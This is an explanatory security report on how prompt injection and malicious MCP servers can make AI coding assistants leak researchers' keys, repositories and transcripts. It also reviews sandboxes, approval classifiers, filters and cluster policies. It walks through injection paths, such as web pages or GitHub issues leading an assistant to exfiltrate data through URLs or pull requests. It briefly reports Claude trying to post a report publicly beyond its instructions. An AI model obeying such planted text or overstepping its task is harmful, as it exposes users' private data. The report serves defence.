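Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives the best-known rule for judging a setup. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that combines:

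- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

The attack works only if the assistant reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send data out. Strangers can put instructions in the text to collect the data and send it to them. Removing any one of these three conditions stops the attack.

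### Why all the servers count together

The three parts can come from different servers because one model reads from and writes to all of them. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates this with a weather server whose text leads the assistant to query a banking server.

Hardly any tool has all three parts by itself. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers that users can run on their own machines. They tested the suspicious ones in a real application and confirmed that 1,062 could supply at least one part. Of these, 1,043 supplied exactly one, and only two supplied all three. A user who examines tools one at a time will therefore find little to worry about.

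The study probably undercounts the tools that can send data out. It classed only six tools as able to both bring in outside text and send data out, but any tool that fetches a web page from an address the model chooses can do both, because the model can put data in the address.

*Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), a larger study, also concludes that reviewers have to look at chains of tools. Its software scanned 10,121 servers and reported 27,123 problems. The researchers checked 150 of these reports by hand and confirmed 124 in a sandbox.

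Nobody knows how many users have connected all three parts. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of 9,200 server entries from public projects, suggests future research into which servers people combine.

The rule also doesn't show how likely a theft is. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick such an assistant, which is less true of the strongest models now. And many setups that look like a leak are harmless. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) searched public projects for places where a credential might flow out to the network. Their experimental check flagged six projects, all false alarms. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it.

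### Where the rule fails

A malicious local server can steal data without the assistant reading any untrusted text, because the server's own code can open the user's files and send them away. The MIOU servers did this before the assistant had called any tools. Someone who connects only such a server and never lets the assistant read a web page seems to pass Willison's test, but can still have every key on the machine stolen.

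The rule also doesn't cover accidental leaks. If an assistant sends interview transcripts to its provider, this may break an ethics agreement even if no attacker is involved.

A tool description is untrusted content if the user has no reason to trust the server's author, but people can overlook this because they tend to look for untrusted content in web pages and emails.

### A researcher with four servers

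Suppose a researcher has connected four honest servers to an assistant. The table shows what each contributes.

| Server | Strangers' text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, open to the whole home directory | Downloaded papers and projects | Keys, drafts, transcripts | None |
| GitHub, with a token for all repositories | Issues and comments | Private repositories | Public comments and pull requests |
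| Web reader | Any page | None | The address of the next page it requests |
| Slack, posting only | None | None | Messages and their link previews |

An attack can start from any entry in the second column, reach any entry in the third and leave through any entry in the fourth. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths, including these:

- A web page leads the assistant to an SSH key in the home directory, which leaves in the address of another web page.
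- A GitHub issue leads it to a private repository, whose contents leave in a public pull request.
- A downloaded paper leads it to an interview transcript, which leaves through a Slack link preview.
- A web page leads it to a draft in a private repository, which leaves in a public GitHub comment.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the second path with the GitHub server alone. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) demonstrates something close to the first, using an assistant with one server that fetched web pages and another that converted files to text. When the user asked for a certain page, a hidden paragraph on it led the assistant to open a system file. The assistant then used the web-page server again to request an address on the attacker's website that ended with the file's contents.

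Snyk's attack relied on a flaw, now fixed, that let the converter open any file. The researcher with four servers opened her home directory on purpose, so her setup has no such flaw to fix. Snyk used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and gives no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a current model would do the same.

Adding or removing one server changes the number of paths a great deal:

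| Change | Sources × private stores × exits | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 |
| Remove Slack | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| Remove the web reader | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Remove the file server | 2 × 1 × 3 | 6 |
| Remove GitHub | 2 × 1 × 2 | 4 |
| Add email, reading and sending | 4 × 3 × 4 | 48 |
| Add a calculator | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 |

These numbers aren't probabilities, and an attacker needs only one path that works. Removing any one server still leaves a path open. The only pair whose removal closes every path is files and GitHub, and without them the researcher would probably lose most of her reasons for having the assistant.

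If each of n servers adds at most one source, one store and one exit, there can be at most n³ paths. *Trivial Trojans* therefore overstates the growth, at least for paths of this kind, when it claims that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". Still, adding one email server increases the researcher's paths from 18 to 48.

The calculator adds no paths if it is benign. If it is malicious and runs outside a sandbox, it can take everything in the home directory by itself, a case the trifecta does not cover.

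Coding assistants complicate the count because they have built-in tools. Claude Code can read files and run commands without any MCP server, so removing the file server would reduce the risk much less than the table indicates.

### Settings that let strangers' code run

Most of the malicious local servers found so far relied on running with the user's full permissions. The programs in the Oura and MIOU cases would have found far less to steal in a sandbox that hid the home directory.

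But some sandboxes leave files readable. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, recommends a mode in which the assistant can read everything the user can read but can change files only in its working folder. This protects the user's other files from damage, but not from theft.

Fetching packages without a fixed version can also let new code in. Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat examined 2,660 public projects that included a setup for an AI assistant. Of these, 1,063 configured MCP servers, and 260 of those (24.5%) named at least one server package without specifying a version. The same settings file can then run different code next month, though tools such as npx may reuse a copy they have already downloaded.

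The 24.5% figure describes projects that advertise their AI tooling, and private setups may be better or worse. It also covers only the server packages, not their dependencies, so the share of projects exposed to changing code is probably higher. The infected LiteLLM release reached the FutureSearch laptop through such a dependency.

A downloaded project can also bring its own servers and permissions. The assistant is supposed to ignore these until the user trusts the project, but Claude Code has failed to do so more than once. GitHub (2026) published an advisory for another such flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in March 2026. A project's settings could switch Claude Code to a mode that skips permission checks, which kept the trust dialog from appearing. Anthropic fixed this, and according to Kapner and colleagues, newer versions ignore project settings that turn on that mode.

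### Settings that widen what an attacker can reach

The access granted by a server's token limits what an injected instruction can do. The GitHub and Supabase demonstrations both used keys with far more access than the task needed. UpGuard (2026) says the kind of key used with Supabase is a common choice during development because it saves developers from dealing with the database's access rules.

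If the researcher with four servers swapped her GitHub token for one that could only read a single public repository, GitHub would still bring in strangers' text, but it would no longer expose private data or provide a way to send data out. The number of paths would fall from 18 to six, the same as if she had removed the file server.

Long-lived tokens raise the risk because a stolen copy stays usable for longer. Many stolen copies do keep working, as GitGuardian found when it retested keys from 2022. Replacing tokens every hour would make a stolen copy useless much sooner, but it would not stop an injected instruction, which works through whatever token the server holds at that moment.

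Keys in plain configuration files add to both problems. Owners have published thousands of them on GitHub, and a file server with access to the home directory can read the copies on the laptop. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, which is invented, a social-media post leads the assistant to open its own MCP configuration file and email the contents to the attacker. The file is a good target because it may hold the keys to every other service the user has connected, which the attacker can then use without the assistant.

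### Settings that remove a barrier

An assistant that acts without asking gives the user no chance to notice a strange request. UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public GitHub in January 2026 and counted what their owners had approved in advance:

| Approved without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Fetching from or sending to any web address with the program curl | 21.3% |
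| Publishing changes to GitHub | 19.7% |
| Running any Python program | 14.5% |
| Running any command at all | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. The first two permissions can be used to send data out, and curl can also bring in untrusted text, so a single line allowing curl in this file can add two parts of the trifecta without any MCP server.

The files in UpGuard's sample are meant to stay private, so the sample favours people who publish things they shouldn't. UpGuard also overstates the risk from the 29% of files that allow "find", a search program that can start other programs. Claude Code still requires the user's approval before "find" starts another program, as Kapner and colleagues discovered after making the same mistake.

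In auto mode, now Claude Code's default, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe, according to Anthropic. The user sees less, but actions are still checked, unlike in a setup that approves everything. Asking the user every time has a different weakness: people can approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

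Open network access helps nearly every attack, because both malware and a misled assistant have to send the data out. UpGuard found that 11.4% of the permission files let the assistant fetch pages from anywhere or from broad sites such as GitHub. In the four-server example, blocking unknown addresses would stop data from leaving through the web reader, but it could still leave through GitHub and Slack.

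Some local servers also accept connections from other machines. A server that the application starts over stdio has no network address, so outsiders can't connect to it. A server that uses HTTP may have an address that others can reach, and if it requires no login, they can call its tools directly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the public internet, assumes an attacker who connects this way. It lists databases, cloud storage, and other machines on the server's private network among the resources at risk. A home router usually blocks such connections from the internet, but not from other devices on the same Wi-Fi.

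A badly written server is unsafe even if it uses stdio. Snyk found an MCP server for Amazon's cloud that let extra commands through. An outsider couldn't reach the server, but a comment hidden in a project file led Cursor to add a command to an ordinary request to list stored files.

### How far can these settings be ranked?

There seems to be no study that compares users who differ in one setting and counts who lost data. Kapner and colleagues say plainly that they did not estimate the likelihood of incidents, and UpGuard counted permissions, not victims. The settings can only be ranked by how well the evidence connects them to real attacks:

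1. **Unvetted or changing code, run without a sandbox.** Criminals have published such code repeatedly, and it ran on at least one MCP user's laptop.
2. **Keys in plain files.** Thousands are public, many still worked when GitGuardian tested them, and malware searches for these files by name.
3. **Broad tokens and automatic approval, where the assistant reads strangers' text.** Researchers have shown this many times, and Tenet did so at real companies, but no confirmed criminal theft depended on it.
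4. **Servers that a project defines.** The demonstrations work, but there is no public evidence of successful attacks.

Network access doesn't belong on this list because it makes all four items worse. Servers that listen for connections are hard to place on the list. Attackers look for them, and one played a part in the Chainstack break-in, but that was a company's system, not a laptop.

The third item may deserve a higher place, since thefts through an assistant's normal tools are the hardest to detect.

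### Shared clusters

Many researchers run their calculations on a cluster, a group of powerful computers shared by hundreds of people. The login keys stored on a researcher's laptop often give access to the cluster too. Purdue RCAC, Purdue University's computing centre, publishes a local MCP server that uses these keys to run commands and read files on the cluster. As RCAC writes, the assistant gets the same access the user has, "and nothing more". But that access can include a whole group's shared data, and instructions in a web page the assistant reads on the laptop could direct it to that data.

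Charles University in Prague offers similar servers with tighter limits on what the assistant can do. Its *AI Interfaces for Chimera* warns that anything the servers return, including logs and pieces of the user's data, may reach the AI company, and advises users to have the assistant show its exact plan before it changes anything. Yet the page's sample settings for Google's Gemini mark both servers as trusted, which turns off Gemini's approval prompts for their tools. A researcher who copies these settings loses prompts that would help them follow the advice about reviewing changes.

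Running the assistant on the cluster itself creates other problems. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* notes that choosing a project folder doesn't necessarily keep the assistant out of the home directory, where users keep keys. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, adds that other users may be able to see short programs that an assistant types directly into a command. Any password in such a command would be visible too. A server that accepts connections only from its own machine is fairly private on a laptop, but less so on a shared login computer, because everyone else logged in is on the same machine.

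LUMI also bars researchers from connecting an MCP server on its system to an assistant that runs on another company's computers. A third party could then start work under the researcher's account, which LUMI treats as credential sharing and forbids in its terms. Researchers may connect an assistant that runs on their own workstation.

The centres disagree about how much to allow:

| Centre | Rule |
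|---|---|
| NERSC | Permits coding assistants for authorised project work, and urges caution with outside MCP servers and unpublished data |
| University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* | Permits them if the user approves their commands; bans unattended use |
| Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* (Harvard) | Permits cloud assistants for public data only, unless a contract covers more |
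| Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre | Bans any AI tool that sends data from the cluster to outside servers |

The differences probably stem largely from the data each centre holds. Fred Hutch bans Cursor and Claude Code even in an editor on the researcher's laptop if the editor is connected to the cluster over SSH. Part of the assistant then runs on the cluster and can contact the AI company from there.

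### Notebooks, model hubs and unpublished results

Researchers often work in notebooks, which store code together with its output. A notebook that seems to contain only an analysis may also hold the first rows of a participant table or a key that someone printed while debugging. An assistant that opens the notebook to fix one line will usually send some of that output to its provider.

Software from Hugging Face, the largest hub where researchers share AI models and datasets, normally saves the user's login token in a file in the home directory. A thief with a read-only token can download any private models and datasets the token's owner can open. A token with both read and write access is worse, because the thief could also replace the files of a published model that other people then download and run. Arizona's policy forbids putting tokens of any kind into an assistant's context, but a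 file server with access to the home directory could put one there without the user's knowledge.

An assistant can leak embargoed results, which researchers have agreed not to reveal before a set date, even without an attacker. For example, it might put a finding into a web search to check whether it is new. Once a competitor has read a result, nobody can take it back, whereas the owner of a stolen key can cancel the key. The Kempner Institute classes most unpublished research code, data and results as a level above public, so its default rule excludes much of what a researcher would want help with.

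### Participants' data and personal accounts

Florida State University (FSU) tells users to classify their work by the highest-risk information the agent could reach. A student who asks for help with a chart in a folder that also holds participants' interview transcripts should follow the rules for transcripts, even if the student has only the chart in mind.

FASRC, which runs research clusters at Harvard, holds users responsible for any breach of a data agreement by their agents. UW-Madison's *Claude Code Best Practices* notes that the university has no direct data agreement with Anthropic and advises against using Claude Code with restricted or sensitive data.

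A personal account on a work machine bypasses any contract the university has. FASRC says that using personal accounts or keys for work on its clusters violates Harvard policy. A researcher can do this by accident. The Kempner Institute warns that if a personal Anthropic key is still stored in the computer's environment variables, Claude Code may use it instead of the Harvard login, and always does in the mode for unattended jobs. A researcher who has signed in correctly could then send university data under her personal account's terms.

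## Which defences work, and what do they leave open?

Few defences protect against both prompt injection in text written by strangers and malicious code in a server the user installs. An injection filter can't stop a server program from reading the disk by itself. Even a carefully vetted server will still pass on a bug report that contains hostile instructions.

### Approval prompts and automatic review

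A user could have stopped the attack in the GitHub demonstration by refusing the right approval prompt, but prompts did not help against postmark-mcp, which added a hidden recipient to emails after the user had approved them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

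Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people gradually stop reading. The testers had no files of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

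Auto mode's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The classifier can also stop leaks that involve no attacker. When a report failed to upload to one of Anthropic's internal drives, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

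The classifier does worse on less obvious cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks, including attempts at data theft. It missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Anthropic had earlier reported that the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, though many of them never reached the classifier. These results are compatible because a command that would wreck a machine is easier to recognise than a sensible-looking one the user hadn't authorised. Sending interview transcripts to a service the researcher uses every day would be similarly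 hard to recognise.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each:

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so this test can't show how much auto mode adds. Codex's review cut the rate of successful attacks by more than two-thirds, and OpenAI has since updated the review.

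A similar system, Auto-review, has been Cursor's recommended default since May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the Auto-review classifier runs on small models and can make mistakes. New users can no longer select "Ask Every Time", but they can get the same behaviour by choosing the allowlist mode and leaving the list empty. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, so users who want to see every call now have to change a setting there too.

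Neither a person nor a classifier reviewing tool calls would have stopped MIOU, whose malware ran before the first call.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox has to limit both the files a program can access and the network addresses it can contact. If a program can read an SSH key and contact any address, it can send the key out. If it can change system files, it may be able to remove the network limit.

The built-in sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor cover shell commands but not MCP servers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that MCP servers run "unconstrained on the host". Cursor sends MCP calls to its classifier instead of sandboxing them. A user who turns on either sandbox could easily believe, mistakenly, that it restricts a malicious MCP server.

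The default limits on shell commands are also looser than the word "sandbox" suggests:

| | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Files a command can read | Nearly the whole computer | Files outside the project too, unless the user restricts this |
| Files it can change | The project folder | The project folder and temporary files |
| Addresses it can contact | Domains the user has approved | A built-in list of developers' services, plus the user's additions |

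With these defaults, a command can usually read the user's keys, and only the network limit stops it from sending them out. Cursor's built-in list includes GitHub, npm and Google's cloud services, which accept uploads from anyone with an account. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data out, because the filter checks the site's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Since October 2026, Cursor has offered a "Workspace" setting that makes the assistant ask before it reads anything outside the project. Claude Code users can block reads from the home directory and then allow them again for the project folder.

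To confine MCP servers as well, the user has to put the whole application inside the boundary. A virtual machine can do this, and so can a container, which is an isolated environment that has access only to the folders the user gives it. Anthropic also publishes a free beta tool that can confine either Claude Code with all its servers or a single server. It blocks all network access until the user lists the addresses the program needs.

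A container with one empty folder would have left MIOU nothing to steal, but it would not have stopped the GitHub demonstration, because there the assistant sent data only to a service it was supposed to use. A sandbox also doesn't reduce the data that the model's provider receives.

The published figures on sandboxing measure how often agents interrupt users. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop to ask for permission 40% less often, and Inventive HQ cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in internal use. Fewer prompts may make people read the remaining ones more carefully, but neither figure measures how many thefts a sandbox prevents.

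Users should also check that the sandbox is running. If it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though a setting can prevent this. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some sandboxes inside containers fail silently, and that they don't hide environment variables, where many people keep their keys.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

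A narrow token works even if the model follows every planted instruction, because the service refuses any request the token doesn't cover. With a token for the Pacman repository alone, the assistant in the GitHub demonstration could not have opened the private repositories. A narrow token would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send email and misused it.

A short expiry time limits later use of a stolen token, but it can't stop a theft that takes a few seconds.

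Users can also keep keys out of configuration files by storing them in the operating system's password store or a secrets manager and having the server fetch them when it starts. Publishing the configuration file then doesn't expose the keys. A malicious server still gets them, because the server needs the keys to work.

Keeping the key off the assistant's machine is safer. Cloudflare describes a proxy that adds the credential to each request after it has left the sandbox. Anthropic's cloud sessions similarly hold the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issue limited credentials inside it. An assistant can't leak a key it never had, but a planted instruction could still make it misuse the connection, for instance by copying a private file into a public comment.

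No one seems to have measured how many thefts these steps prevent. They are still easier to rely on than a classifier, because a service that checks permissions returns the same result for the same request every time.

### Pinned versions, approved lists and fingerprints

Pinning a server's own version would have kept out the malicious postmark-mcp release, but not the infected LiteLLM. To stop that, users also have to pin everything the server depends on, using a lock file that lists the exact version of every component. Pinning works best for people who also set aside time to update, because a user who stays on an old version misses security fixes. For example, anyone who had pinned mcp-remote to version 0.1.15 would have kept the flaw that let a remote server run commands.

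A company can keep a list of servers it has checked and permit only those. Such a list would have blocked the Oura clone, but only if it specified the publisher and exact package, because the clone used the original's name. It would not have stopped the planted Sentry errors, which reached developers through an official server.

Fingerprints protect against changes to tool descriptions. When the user approves a server, the application computes a hash of each description, a short code that changes if even one letter of the text does. It recomputes the hashes whenever the server supplies its tool list, and asks the user to approve the server again if any hash has changed. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a related check, which compares tool schemas with a saved baseline and grades how serious each change is.

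Alerting users when a tool's description changes after approval would have caught the WhatsApp demonstration and Deadbugz, where the server replaced a harmless description. It would have missed the poisoned addition tool, which was hostile from the start, and postmark-mcp, which stole data through its code. Honest developers also edit their descriptions, so users who see many alerts about trivial changes may start to approve changes automatically.

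### Scanners and injection filters

Secret scanners can stop many keys from leaking, but they miss some passwords and can't recognise an unpublished result.

Injection filters look for hostile instructions in what the model reads. Their developers often report that they catch more than 90% of attacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, show that such a figure can mean little. They audited their own filter, CASCADE, by reviewing its decision on each of 5,000 test texts, of which 3,479 were attacks.

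CASCADE has several layers. One matches text against fixed patterns and another compares its meaning with known examples. A third, optional layer asks a language model on the same machine. The filter then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. To report a detection rate, the researchers had to decide whether a referral counts as a detection. Without the language model, the same run gives these results:

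| | Referrals count as detections | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 11.7% | 1.5% |

CASCADE referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, who might well approve them without checking, so the first column alone makes it look like a better filter than it was. It blocked only 51 texts, and 23 of those were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

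Adding the language model raised the share of attacks blocked outright to 42.3% and cut referrals to 38.6%. The model reviewed roughly a third of the texts and took about 2.5 seconds for each.

The test texts made the filter look better than it was. About two-thirds were made by placing another text inside one of five fixed templates, and each template appeared only with attacks or only with harmless texts. A rule that recognised only the four attack templates would have caught 72.8% of the attacks without a false alarm, compared with 61.1% for CASCADE's stand-alone engine of 93 patterns. On texts without templates or duplicates, the full filter detected 85.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21.1% of harmless texts, again counting referrals.

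Even with those figures, the filter would be hard to use in practice. If an assistant read 1,000 texts in a week and one was hostile, the filter would probably catch it, but would also flag about 211 harmless texts. This problem is hard to see in the test set, where 70% of the texts were attacks.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş deserve credit for publishing this about their own work, including corrections to two earlier versions of the paper. They had developed CASCADE on the same texts they tested it on, so its results on new material could be worse still. They also compared the published results of six other MCP defences and concluded that no two were comparable:

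- One defence, MCPShield, refused between 2% and 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model behind it.
- Another combined signed descriptions with a model that vetted them. Its full set of protections reduced the share of tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.
- The abstract of a third paper claims a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94%, while its table shows average reductions of 37% to 51%.

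A filter could plausibly catch the addition tool, whose description openly asked for an SSH key. The friendly suggestion in the Pacman issue would be much harder to recognise. Filters are a useful extra layer of defence, but running one doesn't justify giving an assistant more access.

### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

A different approach accepts that the model may believe a planted instruction and tries to make sure that this changes nothing important. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), does this by splitting the work between two models:

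1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the tool calls needed.
2. The second model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against rules about where that data may go.

If the user asks for a summary of the Pacman game's open issues, the program fetches the issues, summarises them and shows the result. The hostile issue can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that opens a private repository, because the model that reads the issue doesn't write the program.

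This protection is stronger than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss could be greater in programming, where an assistant often has to read an error message before deciding what to do next. CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests such as "follow the setup steps in this file", where the user wants the file to determine the actions. Somebody also has to write the rules about where data may go. CaMeL only controls tool calls, so it can't stop a malicious local server from reading the disk.

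Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no special software. It advises that an assistant working without supervision should have at most two of these in one session:

- exposure to untrusted input
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule resembles Willison's, but its third item also covers damaging actions that send nothing out, such as deleting files. One drawback is that users have to split their work into sessions, and text can still pass between them. If the assistant saves notes from a hostile web page in one session and reads them in the next, the second session also has untrusted input.

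### What the specification and official bodies ask for

The MCP specification leaves most of these defences to applications. Its July 2026 revision still only recommends approval prompts. It does require servers to check their inputs and control access, but a malicious server can ignore those requirements.

The July revision still lets a server's tool list change over time, but no longer as a side effect of other requests. Deadbugz changed its tool descriptions after three tool calls, which the new rule appears to forbid. An application that sees such a change has a good reason to disconnect.

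Authorisation, the process by which a server checks what a client may do, is optional. When a remote server uses it, it follows OAuth, the system behind "log in with Google" buttons, in which the user logs in at the service and the application receives a limited token instead of the password. Two requirements are meant to prevent credentials from working in the wrong place:

- A server must not accept a token that was issued for a different service.
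- An application must not reuse its registration details with a different login service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

The OAuth rules reduce the damage when one service is compromised, but they don't stop prompt injection. They also do little for local servers, because those normally take their keys from the computer's environment.

The same revision begins to phase out Roots, a feature that let applications specify which folders a server should use. IntuitionLabs describes it as advisory, so users should never have relied on it to confine a server. The revision also creates a small new risk by letting remote servers have chosen arguments copied into message headers, where network equipment may be able to read them. The specification advises developers not to copy passwords, keys or personal information this way.

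OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. It recommends giving the model as little access as possible, marking outside content as untrusted and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. Its separate list for MCP includes tool poisoning, a category that also covers rug pulls and shadowing.

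Britain's National Cyber Security Centre goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), warning that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advises them to limit what a misled model can do and to keep logs that would reveal an attack. The test results support this advice. Models and filters have improved greatly, but when they fail, the user is still protected if the access token has narrow permissions or the system has no network connection.

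### Applying the defences to four servers

The researcher's setup, with file, GitHub, web and Slack servers, had 18 paths by which a stranger's text could make the assistant read private data and send it out. The table shows how each defence affects the four paths described earlier and how many of the 18 remain.

| Measure | Web page → SSH key → web address | GitHub issue → private repository → pull request | Downloaded paper → transcript → Slack preview | Web page → private draft → GitHub comment | Paths left |
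|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server limited to a folder with nothing private or downloaded | Closed | Open | Closed | Open | 6 |
| GitHub token that can only read one public repository | Open | Closed | Open | Closed | 6 |
| Both of these | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | 0 |
| Web reader limited to a few sites where strangers can't post | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | 8 |
| Slack link previews off, trusted colleagues only | Open | Open | Closed | Open | 12 |
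| Pinned versions and fingerprints | Open | Open | Open | Open | 18 |
| Built-in sandbox for shell commands | Open | Open | Open | Open | 18 |

Pinning and fingerprints protect against a server that turns malicious. They close none of the 18 paths counted here, because none of the four servers is malicious. Approval prompts, filters and a more resistant model don't close any paths either, but they can interrupt an attack on any of them.

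The researcher can therefore keep all four servers and close every path by restricting what two of them can access, but she then can't use the assistant on her transcripts or private repositories in that session. She could open a second session for them, with only a file server and a folder of her own material. The transcripts would still go to the model's provider, so she would also need permission to share them, or a model that runs on her own machine.

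If she uses Claude Code or Cursor, she has to restrict the built-in file, web and command-line tools in the same way.

### What to do after a suspected leak

A user who suspects a leak rarely knows at first whether a server stole the data or the assistant sent it. The following order suits both cases:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network and close the assistant. Don't reopen it to investigate, because it may start the same server again, as Cursor did at FutureSearch.
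2. Copy the evidence before cleaning up. This includes the assistant's conversation logs, its configuration files, the server's program files and the list of installed versions. The arguments of past tool calls may show what left and where it went. These copies may contain live keys, so keep them private.
3. Revoke credentials from a different, clean machine, starting with those that control other accounts, such as email, cloud and GitHub. Deleting a key from a file doesn't cancel it. Log out all active sessions too, since a thief with a session token doesn't need the password. Then look through each service's access records for logins or downloads nobody can explain.
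4. Check other machines that use the same server, project or synchronised settings, including build servers and cluster accounts. Look at the server list in every assistant, because SANDWORM_MODE added itself to several. If malware ran, reinstalling the system is safer than trying to remove it.
5. Tell the people affected. At a university, this normally means the security office first, and then the ethics board or the owner of a dataset if their data was involved. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authorities, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A researcher who waits until she is certain may use up most of that time.

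If the assistant posted the data on a public page, the user can delete the page but should assume that someone has copied it. If the data went only to the model's provider, revoking keys is still sensible, and the user can delete the conversation and ask the provider how long it keeps the text. Transcripts and unpublished results have no key to revoke, so the user can help most by finding out exactly which files leaked and telling participants or co-authors while they can still act.
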